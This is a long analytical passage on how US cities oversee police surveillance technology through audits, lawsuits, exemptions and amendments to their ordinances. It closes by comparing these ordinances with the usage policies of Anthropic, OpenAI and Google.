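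The Inspector General could test the rules on sharing and access more directly. User logs for 2025 contained no sign that analysts had sent surveillance data to outsiders. Of the more than 1,200 people with accounts on the police evidence system, 33 could open the plate reader database. The police shut down the database and deleted its records after the new state law on plate data.

Private cameras posed a different problem because the approved documents gave reviewers little to check them against. By October 2026, 23 privately owned cameras were sending live video to the centre, and the owners of another 893 had registered them so that analysts could ask for footage. The Inspector General concluded that the police and city leaders had paid too little attention to private cameras when they wrote and approved the impact reports. The council had approved the reports without correcting the omission,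 and the review found it only after the system was running.

The City Auditor published a separate report at about the same time. *Recent SPD Surveillance Audits Highlight Overreach, Vulnerabilities* (Sundberg, 2026) reports that the two reviews together found unauthorised traffic cameras streaming to the crime centre and federal access to traffic camera data. These cameras belong to the department that failed four of the six parts of its 2024 review. The City Auditor published that review in September 2025, the same month the council voted to connect the cameras to the crime centre.

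Seattle's mayor had also ordered an outside audit from the Policing Project at New York University, which prefers regulating police technology to banning it. The project published its findings on 9 November 2026. It recommended that investigators get a warrant before searching surveillance footage, according to Barnett's *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center* (2026). FOX 13 Seattle's *NYU audit urges warrants for Seattle police surveillance video* (2026) describes the warrants as a safeguard against retracing a person's movements, and reports that the system wasn't logging some AI searches. Without a log, an auditor can't find out later who ran a search or whom they were looking for.

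The police told PubliCola that they hadn't used the cameras to retrace anyone's movements, largely because switching from camera to camera would be cumbersome. They had no written policy against it. If the software improved and officers started retracing people's movements, an auditor might see it in the logs but would struggle to call it a violation.

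## Lawsuits, discipline and other enforcement

The ordinance determines who can act on a violation and what they can ask for. The ACLU's model bill is severe. As Southerland summarises it, the bill makes a violation a crime and also lets people sue the city. A judge can order an agency to stop breaking the law or to carry out a duty it has neglected. People can ask a court to suppress evidence that an agency gathered unlawfully, and the agency must delete the data after giving defendants anything that could help them against a criminal charge.

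The laws that cities have passed seem to be weaker. The digital rights group EFF, which has itself sued to enforce such laws, compared the first 18 of them. It took its best examples of enforcement from five different places, which suggests that few if any of the 18 have a full set of remedies:

- Boston lets any person sue over any violation.
- Oakland allows damages for people whom an agency unlawfully surveilled.
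- Davis, California, pays all the reasonable legal fees of a plaintiff who wins. Some cities cap these fees far below the cost of a case.
- Somerville, Massachusetts, keeps unlawfully gathered evidence out of court.
- Lawrence, Massachusetts, disciplines staff who break the law.

In San Francisco, only a person affected by a violation can sue. That person must first give written notice and wait 30 days for the city to correct the problem. EFF objects to both kinds of limit. People rarely know that a covert system has recorded them, and an agency that is given time to correct a violation can ignore the law until someone threatens to sue.

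A waiting period is useful for minor violations, since a city can post a late report in a day without paying lawyers. It works badly for anything more serious. A city can't take back data that another agency has already copied. San Francisco also can't easily adopt a missing use policy in 30 days, because a proposed policy has to be online for at least that long before the supervisors consider it, so the only quick correction is to stop using the technology.

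Detroit's ordinance makes it unlawful for a department to break the rules but gives residents no right to sue. Seattle can take an unapproved tool away from the police, but its ordinance isn't aimed at individual officers, as a city auditor explained in PubliCola's *SPD Detective's Use of Prohibited Facial Recognition Software Raises Questions* (2020).

### Oakland's plate readers

In 2021, Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission recommended that police stop using license plate readers for two years because audits and annual reports were missing. Councilmember Sheng Thao helped the police and the commission agree on a compromise policy, according to the City of Oakland's *Sheng Thao Works with Chief, Privacy Commission and Council*.

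Brian Hofer, who served on the commission, also went to court. In September 2021 he and Secure Justice, the nonprofit he runs, sued the city for sharing plate data in breach of its ordinance and of SB 34, a state law that bars California police from sharing this data with agencies outside the state. The case ended in early 2024 when the police agreed to follow their own rules, according to Briefly's *Oakland police hit with lawsuit for sharing license plate camera data*. The police were already supposed to follow those rules, but the settlement gave the plaintiffs a written promise to enforce.

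Secure Justice filed a new suit in November 2025 to enforce the revised policy, as Davis Vanguard reported in *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025). The plaintiffs allege that Oakland police began breaking the policy on the day it took effect, and that federal and out-of-state agencies obtained plate data through Flock's network. They also accuse the police of avoiding competitive bidding by misleading the council with a claim that only ShotSpotter could provide gunshot detection. They asked the court to stop Oakland from using plate readers at all.

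The Oakland police had already answered similar accusations that summer. In *Did OPD provide ICE with surveillance camera data?*, Wolfe (2025) reports that they assured privacy advocates in June that they weren't sharing camera data with federal agencies, but that a San Francisco Standard report in July called this into question. The newspaper first wrote that Oakland officers had given data to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), then changed this to say they had fulfilled one request related to an ICE investigation.

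In *OPD Response to San Francisco Standard Article* (2025), the Oakland Police Department called both versions misleading and wrote that no Oakland officer had been involved. The department shares plate data with more than 80 Californian agencies, all subject to a state law against using their resources for immigration enforcement. Each agency must declare on a form that it complies with state law.

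This directly answers the claim that Oakland's officers helped ICE, but it doesn't settle whether officers elsewhere in California searched Oakland's records for federal agencies, because a form can't prevent that. The plaintiffs cite "millions of searches by external agencies", but state law allows other Californian agencies to search, so the total doesn't show how many were unlawful.

Despite the suit, the council voted 7–1 a month later to expand the camera network, Local News Matters reported. The case was apparently still undecided in August 2026, since one guess about why the camera contract was unsigned was that the city was waiting for the result. The police had brought a revised plate reader policy to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission that June.

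### Two disputes in San Francisco

San Francisco's missing police policies also led to legal action. Secure Justice gave the city notice in June 2023 and took action in July 2024, long after the 30 days had run out. This didn't clear the backlog, which the San Francisco Controller's Office still reported in October 2025. The city blamed the backlog partly on a lack of staff. The auditors listed costly legal risks as one result of having nobody monitor compliance.

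In 2025, journalists found that San Francisco's police had given agencies outside California direct access to their license plate database. EFF and the ACLU of Northern California sent the police a demand letter and asked for records. That December, a plaintiff filed a proposed class action in federal court over data from the city's nearly 500 cameras. The city replied that it had taken steps to keep out agencies from other states, according to Bloomberg Tax's *San Francisco Sued Over License Plate Cameras, Data Sharing* (2025).

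The case closed after a month, presumably without a ruling on whether the sharing was lawful. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Moore v. City and County of San Francisco* describes claims under California's plate reader law and the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. It mentions none under the surveillance ordinance, perhaps because the state law addresses data sharing more directly.

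### Detroit's gunshot sensors

Detroit's police must post an impact report online at least 14 days before any council hearing on a new surveillance technology. In 2022 they wanted to extend their ShotSpotter contract and sign a second one to cover more neighbourhoods. Together the contracts were worth $8.5 million, according to the news site BridgeDetroit. They were on committee agendas in June, July and September, but the police had not posted a report. The council approved the extension on 27 September, and the police posted the report the next day. The council approved the expansion on 11 October.

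Residents and a local nonprofit sued that November. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2023, partly because the judge counted 14 days between the report's posting and the second vote, although the dates are 13 days apart. In October 2025 the Michigan Court of Appeals voted two to one to reverse part of that decision. Swartzle (2025), in *Eagan v City of Detroit*, wrote for the majority that the police had repeatedly broken the posting rule, because it applies to every hearing, not only the final vote.

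Detroit had argued that it didn't need to follow the procedure for equipment it already had. The ordinance exempts a new model that closely resembles a "previously approved" one. The majority read this to mean approved under the ordinance, so the sensors that the city had bought in 2020, before the ordinance existed, didn't count.

The residents lost on a different point. They complained that the report was too thin, but they couldn't identify any standard in the ordinance for how much detail is enough. The police had written something substantive on each required subject, and the court accepted that as sufficient. A resident who wants to challenge a boilerplate report in court will probably need an ordinance with more exact requirements.

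Even the successful claim may achieve little. The majority thought it "not at all clear that there is any remedy". The ordinance forbids contracts that conflict with it, but the residents had shown a conflict only in how the police obtained approval, not in any term of the contracts. The judges also gave the police credit for meeting residents and answering the council's questions that summer. They sent the question of a remedy back to the trial court, along with the city's argument that the residents had waited too long to sue.

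The residents' lawyers had cited older cases in which Michigan courts held cities strictly to competitive bidding rules. One of them, John Philo, told BridgeDetroit that there was a double standard, since a contractor can lose its contract over a breach of procurement rules but apparently not over a breach of public oversight rules. The city's chief lawyer replied that the ruling didn't void the use of ShotSpotter.

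The judges also disagreed about whether the residents could sue. The majority allowed it because some residents lived in an area with sensors, so the surveillance affected them differently from people elsewhere in Detroit. Kelly (2025), dissenting in *Eagan v City of Detroit*, compared a sensor to a person who hears a gunshot and calls the police, and thought that living near a sensor gave the residents no special injury. Under the majority's test, perhaps nobody could have sued if the police had put sensors in every neighbourhood, because everyone would have had the same complaint.

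The residents won their appeal only eight months before the expansion contract they were challenging was due to expire, on 30 June 2026. The council approved another nine months that day, according to Osborne and Herak's *Detroit City Council renews ShotSpotter after emotional testimony, heated council debate* (2026). The vote was 5–4 and the cost was $2.1 million, according to WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026).

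### A detective in Seattle

Seattle's best-known case concerns Clearview AI, a program that compares a photograph of a face with pictures from the internet. In 2020, a resident learned through a records request that someone in the police department had used it, although the department had said publicly that it stopped using face recognition in 2018. The city's Office of Police Accountability received a complaint that November and closed the case less than six months later.

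The office found that a detective had heard about Clearview at a training institute in October 2019 and signed up for a free trial with his police email address (Myerberg, 2021, *Closed Case Summary*). He ran about 30 searches, 20 of them for other agencies, and got one match. He kept no record of the searches and didn't tell a supervisor.

The office decided that he hadn't broken the surveillance ordinance. The law covers technology that can "observe or analyze the movements, behavior, or actions of identifiable individuals", and the office reasoned that Clearview only searches a database of public photographs. This literal reading left a tool for identifying people outside a surveillance law. Myerberg conceded that secret, undocumented use was exactly what the ordinance was meant to prevent.

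The detective still received a one-day unpaid suspension for unprofessional conduct. (Southerland writes that he was reprimanded and that the police had directly violated the ordinance, but the official record differs on both points.) The detective said in his defence that he had read the ordinance, believed it didn't cover Clearview and had never received training on it. The office confirmed that, two years after the ordinance took effect, the department had not trained officers on it and had no policy on it.

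The case affected the law more than it affected the detective. Southerland reports that the city council then identified face recognition as surveillance technology under the ordinance, and that campaigners won a countywide ban on government use of it.

The ACLU of Washington pointed out that this had happened before. In 2014 Seattle's police secretly bought social media tracking software from Geofeedia, in breach of an earlier surveillance law, and the public learned of it only through records requests. Reviewers also examined the use of traffic cameras and of infrared cameras on county aircraft during protests in Seattle, and found no improper use of either.

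### Live face recognition in New Orleans

*Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) reports that a 2022 New Orleans ordinance limited face recognition to searches in specific violent crime cases. From early 2023, a nonprofit called Project NOLA sent police officers live alerts when its cameras recognised someone on a watch list. This was probably the first such system in a major American city, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city* (2025). Project NOLA had no contract with the police, so the council had no purchase to examine.

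The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025. She said one of her captains had raised the problem, but this was about two months after The Washington Post started requesting records, according to Newser's *New Orleans Is Peppered With Facial Recognition Cameras*. Bryan Lagarde, the former officer who runs the network, told Michigan Public (2025) that he had been open about face recognition from the start. Kirkpatrick promised to stop anything outside the ordinance.

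The pause seems to have been incomplete. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, cites emails from November 2025 in which officers were still sending Lagarde photographs of suspects to find. Stanley works for the ACLU, which opposes the programme, and infers from the emails that the practice continued into 2026. The researcher who obtained them had received no later records and found no order telling officers to stop.

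The researcher filed a complaint against the officers, and the police dismissed it, reasoning that sending a photograph to Project NOLA wasn't a "use" of face recognition. If that were right, an agency could escape almost any limit on a technology by asking a private group to operate it. The council considered but didn't pass a new ordinance that would have authorised the system, so the 2022 limits still applied.

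### How violations come to light

The table lists these eight disputes by the year they became public or someone took formal action, except Geofeedia, which is listed by the year of the purchase. Some of the violations are only alleged.

| Dispute | Who exposed or pursued it first | Forum and result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, Geofeedia, 2014 | Records request | No penalty known | Not applicable |
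| Seattle, Clearview AI, 2020 | Records request | Police accountability office: one-day suspension, but no breach of the ordinance | Under 6 months |
| Oakland, plate readers, 2021 | Privacy Advisory Commission | Court: settlement | About 2½ years |
| Detroit, ShotSpotter, 2022 | Residents | Appeals court: violation found, remedy undecided | Nearly 3 years |
| San Francisco, missing policies, 2023 | Advocacy group | Notice, then legal action; the backlog remained | 13 months from notice to action |
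| New Orleans, face recognition, 2025 | Journalists | Police department: complaint dismissed | Not known |
| Oakland, data sharing, 2025 | Journalists | Court: no ruling known | At least 9 months (to August 2026) |
| San Francisco, data sharing, 2025 | Journalists | Federal court: case closed | 1 month |

The problem first came to light through an official monitor in one of the eight cases, and through records requests, journalists, residents or advocates in the other seven. Two of those seven are debatable, because Detroit's council president asked the police for the missing report before the residents sued, and in New Orleans a police captain raised the alarm. Crediting both to officials would bring their total to three of the eight.

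The list is also incomplete and over-represents outsiders. EFF and other groups have brought further suits, and auditors often find violations that never become a case. Official reviews found late emergency reports in San Francisco, missing access logs in Seattle and the sharing of plate data in San Diego. Adding these three to the original count would make it four to seven.

Official monitors and outsiders mostly find different things. Auditors usually start from a list of known technologies and check whether the agency kept its logs or filed its reports. They would not have found a detective's free trial of Clearview this way, because it wasn't on any list. Outsiders can find such uses through records requests, but only if the agency answers them. In New Orleans, public records law also doesn't cover Project NOLA, because it is private.

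### Penalties

No agency in the eight disputes is known to have lost a technology as a penalty. Detroit kept its sensors and Oakland kept its plate readers. Seattle's detective lost a day's pay for using a program the department had never approved. New Orleans voluntarily paused its alerts, though apparently not completely.

San Diego came closest when its council withdrew authorisation for plate readers. But the police didn't admit breaking any rule, and the council acted through its yearly review, which allowed it to end the programme without proving a violation.

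Courts and councils have an understandable reason to hesitate, since taking away gunshot sensors because the police posted a report late would also punish residents who want them. A judge could impose a milder remedy, such as ordering the police to post the report and the council to hold its hearings and vote again. In Detroit, this would have given residents the informed debate they were suing for while the sensors stayed on. It would have been much more useful in 2022 than three years later, when most of the contract was over.

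## Exemptions, deadlines and amendments to the ordinances

Many surveillance tools never come to a council vote. Some predate the ordinance, and the agency may keep using them while a decision on them is pending. Others are exempt because of which office owns them or what they do. In San Francisco and San Diego, the exemptions have grown since the laws passed, mostly because mayors, police or city lawyers asked for changes.

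### Older technology can wait

The ACLU's model bill requires agencies to stop using older tools that the council hasn't approved in time. San Francisco's law instead lets a department keep using an older tool until the Board of Supervisors approves or refuses a policy for it, so a department that never finishes its policy can keep using the tool indefinitely unless somebody sues.

San Francisco's departments had until 27 December 2019 to submit these policies. According to the San Francisco Controller's Office, the city's technology committee thought departments could not meet the deadline, partly because there were many policies and the city attorney had to review them. The committee gave departments another 90 days, then granted no more formal extensions and concentrated on helping them finish. The supervisors adopted their first policy in July 2021, two years after the law passed. The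 31 older tools that still lacked a policy in the Controller's audit had gone without one for more than five years.

Under the model bill's timetable, the police would have had to get their GPS trackers approved by about the spring of 2020 or switch them off. That deadline would have given them a much stronger incentive to finish the paperwork. But a hard deadline also gives a city a strong incentive to change the law, as San Diego did.

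### San Francisco's exemptions

California law bars cities from interfering with the investigations and prosecutions of sheriffs and district attorneys, who are county officers. San Francisco is both a city and a county, and its ordinance excuses the sheriff and the district attorney wherever compliance would obstruct that work. Each office decides for itself when that is the case and then explains the obstruction in a letter to the Controller and the clerk of the Board of Supervisors.

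The District Attorney exempted 26 technologies this way and the Sheriff exempted 22. No deadline applies to these 48 tools, which outnumber the 31 in the backlog. Both offices argued in their letters that impact reports and use policies would help criminals learn how investigators work and avoid detection.

This worry is reasonable for a covert tracker, but it makes less sense for wearable alcohol monitors, which are among the Sheriff's exempt tools, because the wearer already knows about the monitor. The city's probation departments use the same kind of monitor and have to comply with the ordinance. The Sheriff's GPS tracking is also exempt, although the ordinance covers GPS tracking by the police. Both exempt offices also have face recognition software, which the ordinance generally forbids other departments to use. The auditors suggested a narrower solution, that these offices write policies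 and reports like every other department but could keep the sensitive details confidential.

The police got their own exemptions in March 2024, when voters approved Proposition E, which Mayor London Breed had put on the ballot. The police no longer need an approved policy for body cameras or for drones in vehicle pursuits, even if they run face recognition on the drone's video. The police chief alone can authorise fixed cameras in public places.

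Proposition E also lets the police use any new technology for up to a year before they submit a policy, and then for as long as the supervisors take to decide. New tools therefore stay in use by default, much as old ones do. After a year's trial, the supervisors can look at results instead of a vendor's promises. But rejecting the tool then would mean taking it away from officers who have trained on it and built it into their work, which is harder than declining to buy it.

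San Francisco police started a trial of StarChase's GPS trackers in October 2024. A use policy for such trackers went to the Board of Supervisors in 2026, at least 14 months later, with the mayor and five supervisors as sponsors. The order that set up the trial had rules for training, deployment and reporting after each use, but the supervisors hadn't voted on them.

### San Diego's deadline

In June 2022 San Diego's council voted 5–4 to amend its draft surveillance ordinance after a last-minute police request, the San Diego Reader reported. The final version gave departments one year, until September 2023, to get the council's approval for their existing technology. Wray (2023) reports in *San Diego extends deadline for surveillance technology review by three years* that the city would probably have had to pause the use of any tool not approved by the deadline, including some in daily use.

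By July 2023 staff had identified more than 300 technologies and had not finished reviewing any of them. The mayor and council president asked for three more years, and a city spokesperson warned that contracts could expire and operations could be disrupted, according to KPBS (2023). Chloe Madison, an adviser to the mayor, multiplied 300 technologies by nine council districts and told the council that the law required about 2,700 community meetings.

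That total was a worst case. The law requires meetings only in districts where the equipment will be, and several councilmembers proposed presenting a batch of technologies at each one. Batches of ten would have cut the total to 270, still a lot for a city that was struggling to get people to attend the meetings it had. Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* reports that by 2026 the police typically held one central meeting and broadcast it to other sites. According to StateScoop's *Surveillance tech reporting rule pushed back 3 years in San Diego*, one resident told the council that five people and two police officers had attended a session on body cameras, and called it a waste of tax money.

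The council voted unanimously to move the deadline to September 2026. Alliance San Diego, a community organisation, supported the extension but wanted a clear end date and was disappointed that the city hadn't made the reviews a priority. The chair of the Privacy Advisory Board calculated that the city could meet the new deadline by reviewing seven or eight technologies a month.

The council also excluded some administrative databases, such as those for job applicants and residents' service requests. It did not fix another problem, which was that the board wanted to know about vendors before making a recommendation, but staff could not engage a vendor without the council's approval. This partly excuses the police for being slow to name their camera suppliers in 2023. The ordinance still requires staff to notify the board before asking any company for a proposal.

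### The 2024 amendments

Mayor Todd Gloria then asked for broader changes, and the council approved them 6–2 in January 2024. The amended law, the San Diego City Council's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024), lists 17 kinds of technology that don't count as surveillance. Many are hard to object to, such as office computers, medical equipment and sensors that detect a car in a parking space. The city's list of 300 had included Google Maps and the software for email newsletters, according to KPBS's *San Diego exempts police databases, security cameras from surveillance transparency law* (2024).

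Other exemptions cover tools that do hold information about residents. Fixed security cameras at city buildings are exempt. So is ARJIS, a database that dozens of law enforcement agencies in the region use to share photographs, arrest records and records of police field interviews. US Customs and Border Protection can use it too. Officers assigned to a federal task force are exempt for that work. The ordinance defines such a task force as any group or collaboration between city staff and federal or state employees. Read literally, that definition could include a joint operation with the state highway patrol.

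The council did turn down one of the mayor's requests. He wanted to cut the board's time to review each technology from 90 days to 60, but board members persuaded the council that this was unworkable.

At the January meeting, Councilmember Raul Campillo added an exemption for software that the police use to analyse data from already approved or exempt technology. Sean Elo-Rivera, the council president, objected that such software "supercharges" the approved technology. He thought some "common sense" changes were necessary but voted against the whole package.

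Later events supported his objection. In December 2025 the police acquired Flock's Nova, which can combine data from plate readers, emergency calls and other sources. They told neither the board nor the council, because they considered it exempt as analysis software, according to Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026). Police say they aren't using Nova and don't plan to put plate data into it. Councilmember Henry Foster called the use of the exemption inappropriate. The board's chair, Tim Blood, didn't dispute the exemption, but wanted the board to have a say in close cases before the city signs a contract.

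It isn't clear whom the board should talk to. Blood thought the city attorney's office directed the police on how to interpret the ordinance, but the office replied that it only gives advice and doesn't make the final decision. In practice, city departments first judge for themselves whether a new tool counts as surveillance technology. Blood also believes the police would need approval to add data from a covered technology to Nova, since that would expand the tool, but the exemption seems to allow this kind of analysis. His better argument is probably that the approved policy for the plate readers doesn't describe such a use, and the ordinance requires a new vote before staff use a technology in a way its policy doesn't mention.

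### September 2026

In April 2026, San Diego still expected to finish reviewing and approving about 24 remaining technologies by September (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, 2026). By July, it expected only to start by September. The board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026) for July list 24 technologies in about 11 departments, including the library and the city attorney's office. The departments were still writing the documents.

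The 9 September deadline didn't clearly require anyone to switch off existing technology. From that date, existing technology follows the same review as new technology. The four-meeting limit on council decisions starts only when staff bring a tool to the council, so it has no effect if they never do. A resident could argue that using any tool without an approved policy is now illegal, because the ordinance requires approval for purposes that no policy describes. But the ordinance's schedule for reviewing existing tools runs well past the deadline, which suggests that the council expected them to stay in use in the meantime.

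That schedule requires staff to submit at least one technology a month. At that minimum pace, the 24 technologies would take two years, until autumn 2028. The board decided in July to review them by department, which should be faster. It isn't clear whether any department stopped using any of the 24 when the date came.

By then the list was far shorter than 300. The council had approved 54 police technologies, and 24 others were waiting for approval. The exemptions probably removed most of the remaining 220 or so, though the council may have approved some for other departments, and departments may have merged or retired some.

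A tool removed from the list is also no longer subject to the yearly review. The council used that review in November to withdraw authorisation for the plate readers and streetlight cameras, according to KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026). It could not do the same for an exempt database, which has no authorisation to withdraw.

### The case for a narrower law

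These ordinances define surveillance very broadly, which burdens city agencies. San Francisco put people counters, which anonymously count visitors entering a park, through the same process as a drone capable of face recognition. San Diego's law covered the key cards that let employees into city buildings. A review can take an agency hundreds of hours.

Time spent on a people counter left San Francisco's one full-time employee less time for the police department's GPS trackers, which still had no policy. Too broad a definition can therefore leave residents less protected from the tools that would worry them. It also makes public meetings duller, and people who attend a presentation on newsletter software may not return for the one on drones. Axios reported that civil liberties activists in San Diego agreed some listed items weren't surveillance and could be exempt.

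There was a good case for exempting harmless tools from both laws. San Diego exempted them, but it also exempted ARJIS, security cameras and police analysis software. San Francisco did worse, because Proposition E took some drones out of the review process and left the people counter in it. The Controller's auditors concluded that the city may be wasting effort on low-risk uses while leaving high-risk ones without any oversight.

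### San Jose's risk tiers

The auditors pointed to San Jose, where a Digital Privacy Office sorts each proposed use by risk, which determines how much review it gets. The office considers whether the use could punish people or only benefit them, how sensitive and identifying the data are, and whether people have notice and can consent.

| Risk | Written use plan | Public involvement | Who approves |
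|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Not required | None | Privacy office |
| Middle | Required | Plan online for comment | Privacy office |
| High | Required | Plan online for comment, plus meetings in person | Privacy office, after review by the city manager's office and the council |

A people counter would presumably be low-risk, since it collects nothing that identifies anyone and the city uses it to plan services. A hidden GPS tracker would be high-risk on all three counts, whichever department owned it. Nova would be harder to place, because its tier depends on which data the police put into it. San Jose classifies uses rather than products, so adding plate records could move the same software into a higher tier.

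San Jose also had more staff for this work, with four full-time employees and one part-time employee on its privacy and AI team. In 2023 the privacy office checked access logs for the police department's gunshot sensors and plate readers before reporting that officers had followed the use plans.

The system's weak point is that a city office decides which tier a use belongs in, so the council never votes on a use that the office wrongly rates as middle-risk. San Diego's Nova shows how easily such a mistake can happen when the people who want a tool also classify it. San Jose at least gives the job to its privacy office rather than to the department requesting the tool. A city that copied the system could also publish each rating and let an advisory board or a few councillors move a use to a higher tier, which would take little effort.

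The auditors recommended that San Francisco's supervisors amend the ordinance to allow a risk-based approach. The supervisors accepted that risk tiers could be more efficient but formally disagreed with the recommendation. The technology committee had told them that the city had already updated its law after Proposition E and was taking a risk-based approach in practice. The supervisors added that the city currently treats all surveillance technologies as having risk, for equity and consistency between departments.

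The two descriptions of the city's practice seem incompatible. The appeal to consistency is also odd, because the Sheriff's alcohol monitors are exempt and the probation departments' aren't. The auditors marked the recommendation as contested and plan to revisit it, since the latest amendments came after the period they audited. The City Administrator's office was more receptive and agreed to study risk tiers and other alternatives by June 2026.

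### Who asked for the changes

| City and date | Main change | Who asked | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, June 2022 | Changes to the draft ordinance | Police | Council, 5–4 |
| San Diego, July 2023 | Three more years to review existing technology | Mayor and council president | Council, unanimous |
| San Diego, January 2024 | 17 kinds of exempt technology | Mayor | Council, 6–2 |
| San Francisco, March 2024 | Police exemptions and year-long trials | Mayor | Voters |
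| San Francisco, December 2024 | Departments write their own policies; reports every two years | Not known | Board of Supervisors |
| San Francisco, July 2026 | Changes to reporting rules | City attorney's office | Board of Supervisors, 7–4 |

The city's executive branch asked for at least four of these six changes on its own, and for a fifth together with the council president. The requests alone don't show bad intent, since the people who do the paperwork are the first to notice when there is too much of it. But they also have an interest in less oversight, and the same request can reduce both unnecessary paperwork and oversight.

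In 2026, San Francisco passed a single 362-page ordinance that changed important reporting rules, including those on surveillance, despite objections that it was too broad for one vote (Mission Local, 2026). The ordinance came out of work by staff in the city attorney's office with a Stanford University lab that used AI to find redundant passages in the city's laws. *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* (Bultman, 2026) reports critics' complaint that residents would have to wait five years for an objective review of how the city uses surveillance. Software or a lawyer reviewing that much text may well flag a yearly report as redundant if hardly anyone reads it.

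According to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' summary, the December 2024 amendment moved the job of writing use policies from the technology committee to the departments, but it also required the committee to report on existing technology still awaiting approval. This small step towards oversight lets the supervisors see the backlog, though the default rule still lets departments keep using everything in it.

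Other cities have tightened their laws more substantially after a commission, a resident or an inspector found something the police hadn't made clear. Oakland banned predictive policing, Seattle decided to bring face recognition under its ordinance, and New York amended its law in 2025. San Diego's Nova contract was a similar discovery, but by July 2026 the board had done no more than ask the city attorney to explain how the city decides what counts as surveillance technology.

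## Policies that AI laboratories write for themselves

San Diego's mayor had to win a council vote to narrow the city's surveillance ordinance, which he thought covered too much, whereas an AI company that thinks one of its own policies is too strict can change it by posting a new version. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which develop Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, each have an acceptable-use policy for customers and a deployment policy for their own decisions about models. The acceptable-use policy is the closer match to a police use policy.

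### Rules for customers

Some of the companies' terms are stricter than anything in a surveillance ordinance. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to track people's location, movements, communications or associations without their consent. The ban also covers analysing data collected earlier, and Anthropic lists face recognition, predictive policing and monitoring in police investigations as examples. When San Diego's police had the council's permission to search plate records, using Claude to track a driver through those records would apparently still have broken Anthropic's terms. Anthropic does allow police to use Claude for legal research, and customers to analyse aggregated or anonymised data.

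OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban real-time biometric identification in public places, face recognition databases built without people's consent, and predictions of crime based solely on someone's traits or profile. Other police uses need OpenAI's "review and approval", which puts the company in roughly the position of a city council. OpenAI considers who the customer is, what they want to do, what safeguards they have and how they promise to comply. But a council votes in public on a document that anyone can read. The policy doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing what it approves or turns down, so outsiders can't calculate its refusal rate.

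Google last changed its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) on 17 December 2024, and that version was still online in August 2026. The rewrite simplified the language and added examples but no new rules, according to Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, automated systems scan how developers use the Gemini models, and staff investigate projects that repeatedly seem suspicious.

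The table compares how the three policies work. The effective date for Anthropic's policy comes from ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | In effect since 12 November 2026 | In effect since 20 November 2026 | Last modified 17 December 2024 |
| Who enforces it | Safeguards Team | No team named | Trust and Safety Team, for developers using Gemini |
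| Who can make exceptions | Anthropic, for some governments and vetted specialists | OpenAI, case by case | Google, for example for science, art or public benefit |
| What follows a breach | Warning, limits, suspension or termination | Loss of access or other penalties, with an appeal | Limits on access, up to closing the account |

None of the three companies names the people who draft its policy or the executive who approves it. City residents at least know which department wrote the policy and can watch the department's chief answer questions at a hearing. The companies also keep wide discretion over exceptions. For example, Anthropic may agree to different terms with a government customer if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate.

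OpenAI used to check its customers' plans much more widely. In 2022, under its "App Review" process, developers submitted an application and waited for approval. OpenAI's changelog shows that it ended the wait that October and stopped requiring developers to register their applications on 9 November, when it switched to monitoring for violations. ChatGPT came out three weeks later, and OpenAI could hardly have individually approved all the people who then started using its models. The October 2026 revision sets out approval requirements for a much smaller group: police, national security agencies and businesses that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models.

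Customers usually get about a month's warning of a change. OpenAI announced its latest revision 30 days before it took effect, and Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) gave 31 days. Anthropic also offers to email customers about updates and keeps old versions online, such as its *Usage Policy* (2024). This is a better archive than many police departments keep. But the companies announce a finished text, whereas New York's POST Act requires the police to publish a draft and take comments on it.

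### Surveillance and military terms

OpenAI updated its usage policies on 10 January 2024 "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", according to its changelog. The previous version, *Usage policies* (2023), had banned "military and warfare" uses as well as weapons development. The new version kept the weapons ban but dropped the broader military ban, as The Intercept reported that week. OpenAI told reporters that some national security work fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. That may be a good reason for the change, but customers who relied on the changelog wouldn't have known that the military ban had been dropped.

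In February 2025 Google made a similar change to its AI Principles, which limit what Google itself will build. It deleted a list, in place since 2018, of applications the company wouldn't pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Its executives argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security. Google's rules for customers stayed the same, but an acceptable-use policy doesn't limit what the company itself does.

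The US government then pressed Anthropic to loosen its terms. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk on 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Federal contracting officers could face restrictions or extra scrutiny as a result. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

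These two restrictions are much narrower than the published policy, which bans all weapons development and most tracking of individuals. Presumably Anthropic had already relaxed its standard terms for the military, and the two sides were arguing about the remaining limits.

Anthropic kept its broad bans on weapons and tracking in the policy that took effect in November 2026. It also kept the clause on tailored government contracts, so it could waive either ban for the Pentagon without changing the published policy, and the public might never find out.

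OpenAI's latest policy supports national security, intelligence and police uses that the company has approved, but approved customers still can't use its models for mass domestic surveillance and must keep human judgement over the use of force. OpenAI took these terms from a separate set of principles for national security partnerships.

In the Pentagon dispute, the limits would restrain a customer that was also part of the government and could punish the company for keeping them. A company that writes its own policy can refuse a powerful customer, but it has to face the consequences. If a legislature had set the same limits, the Pentagon would have had to argue with the legislature.

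### Rules for releasing models

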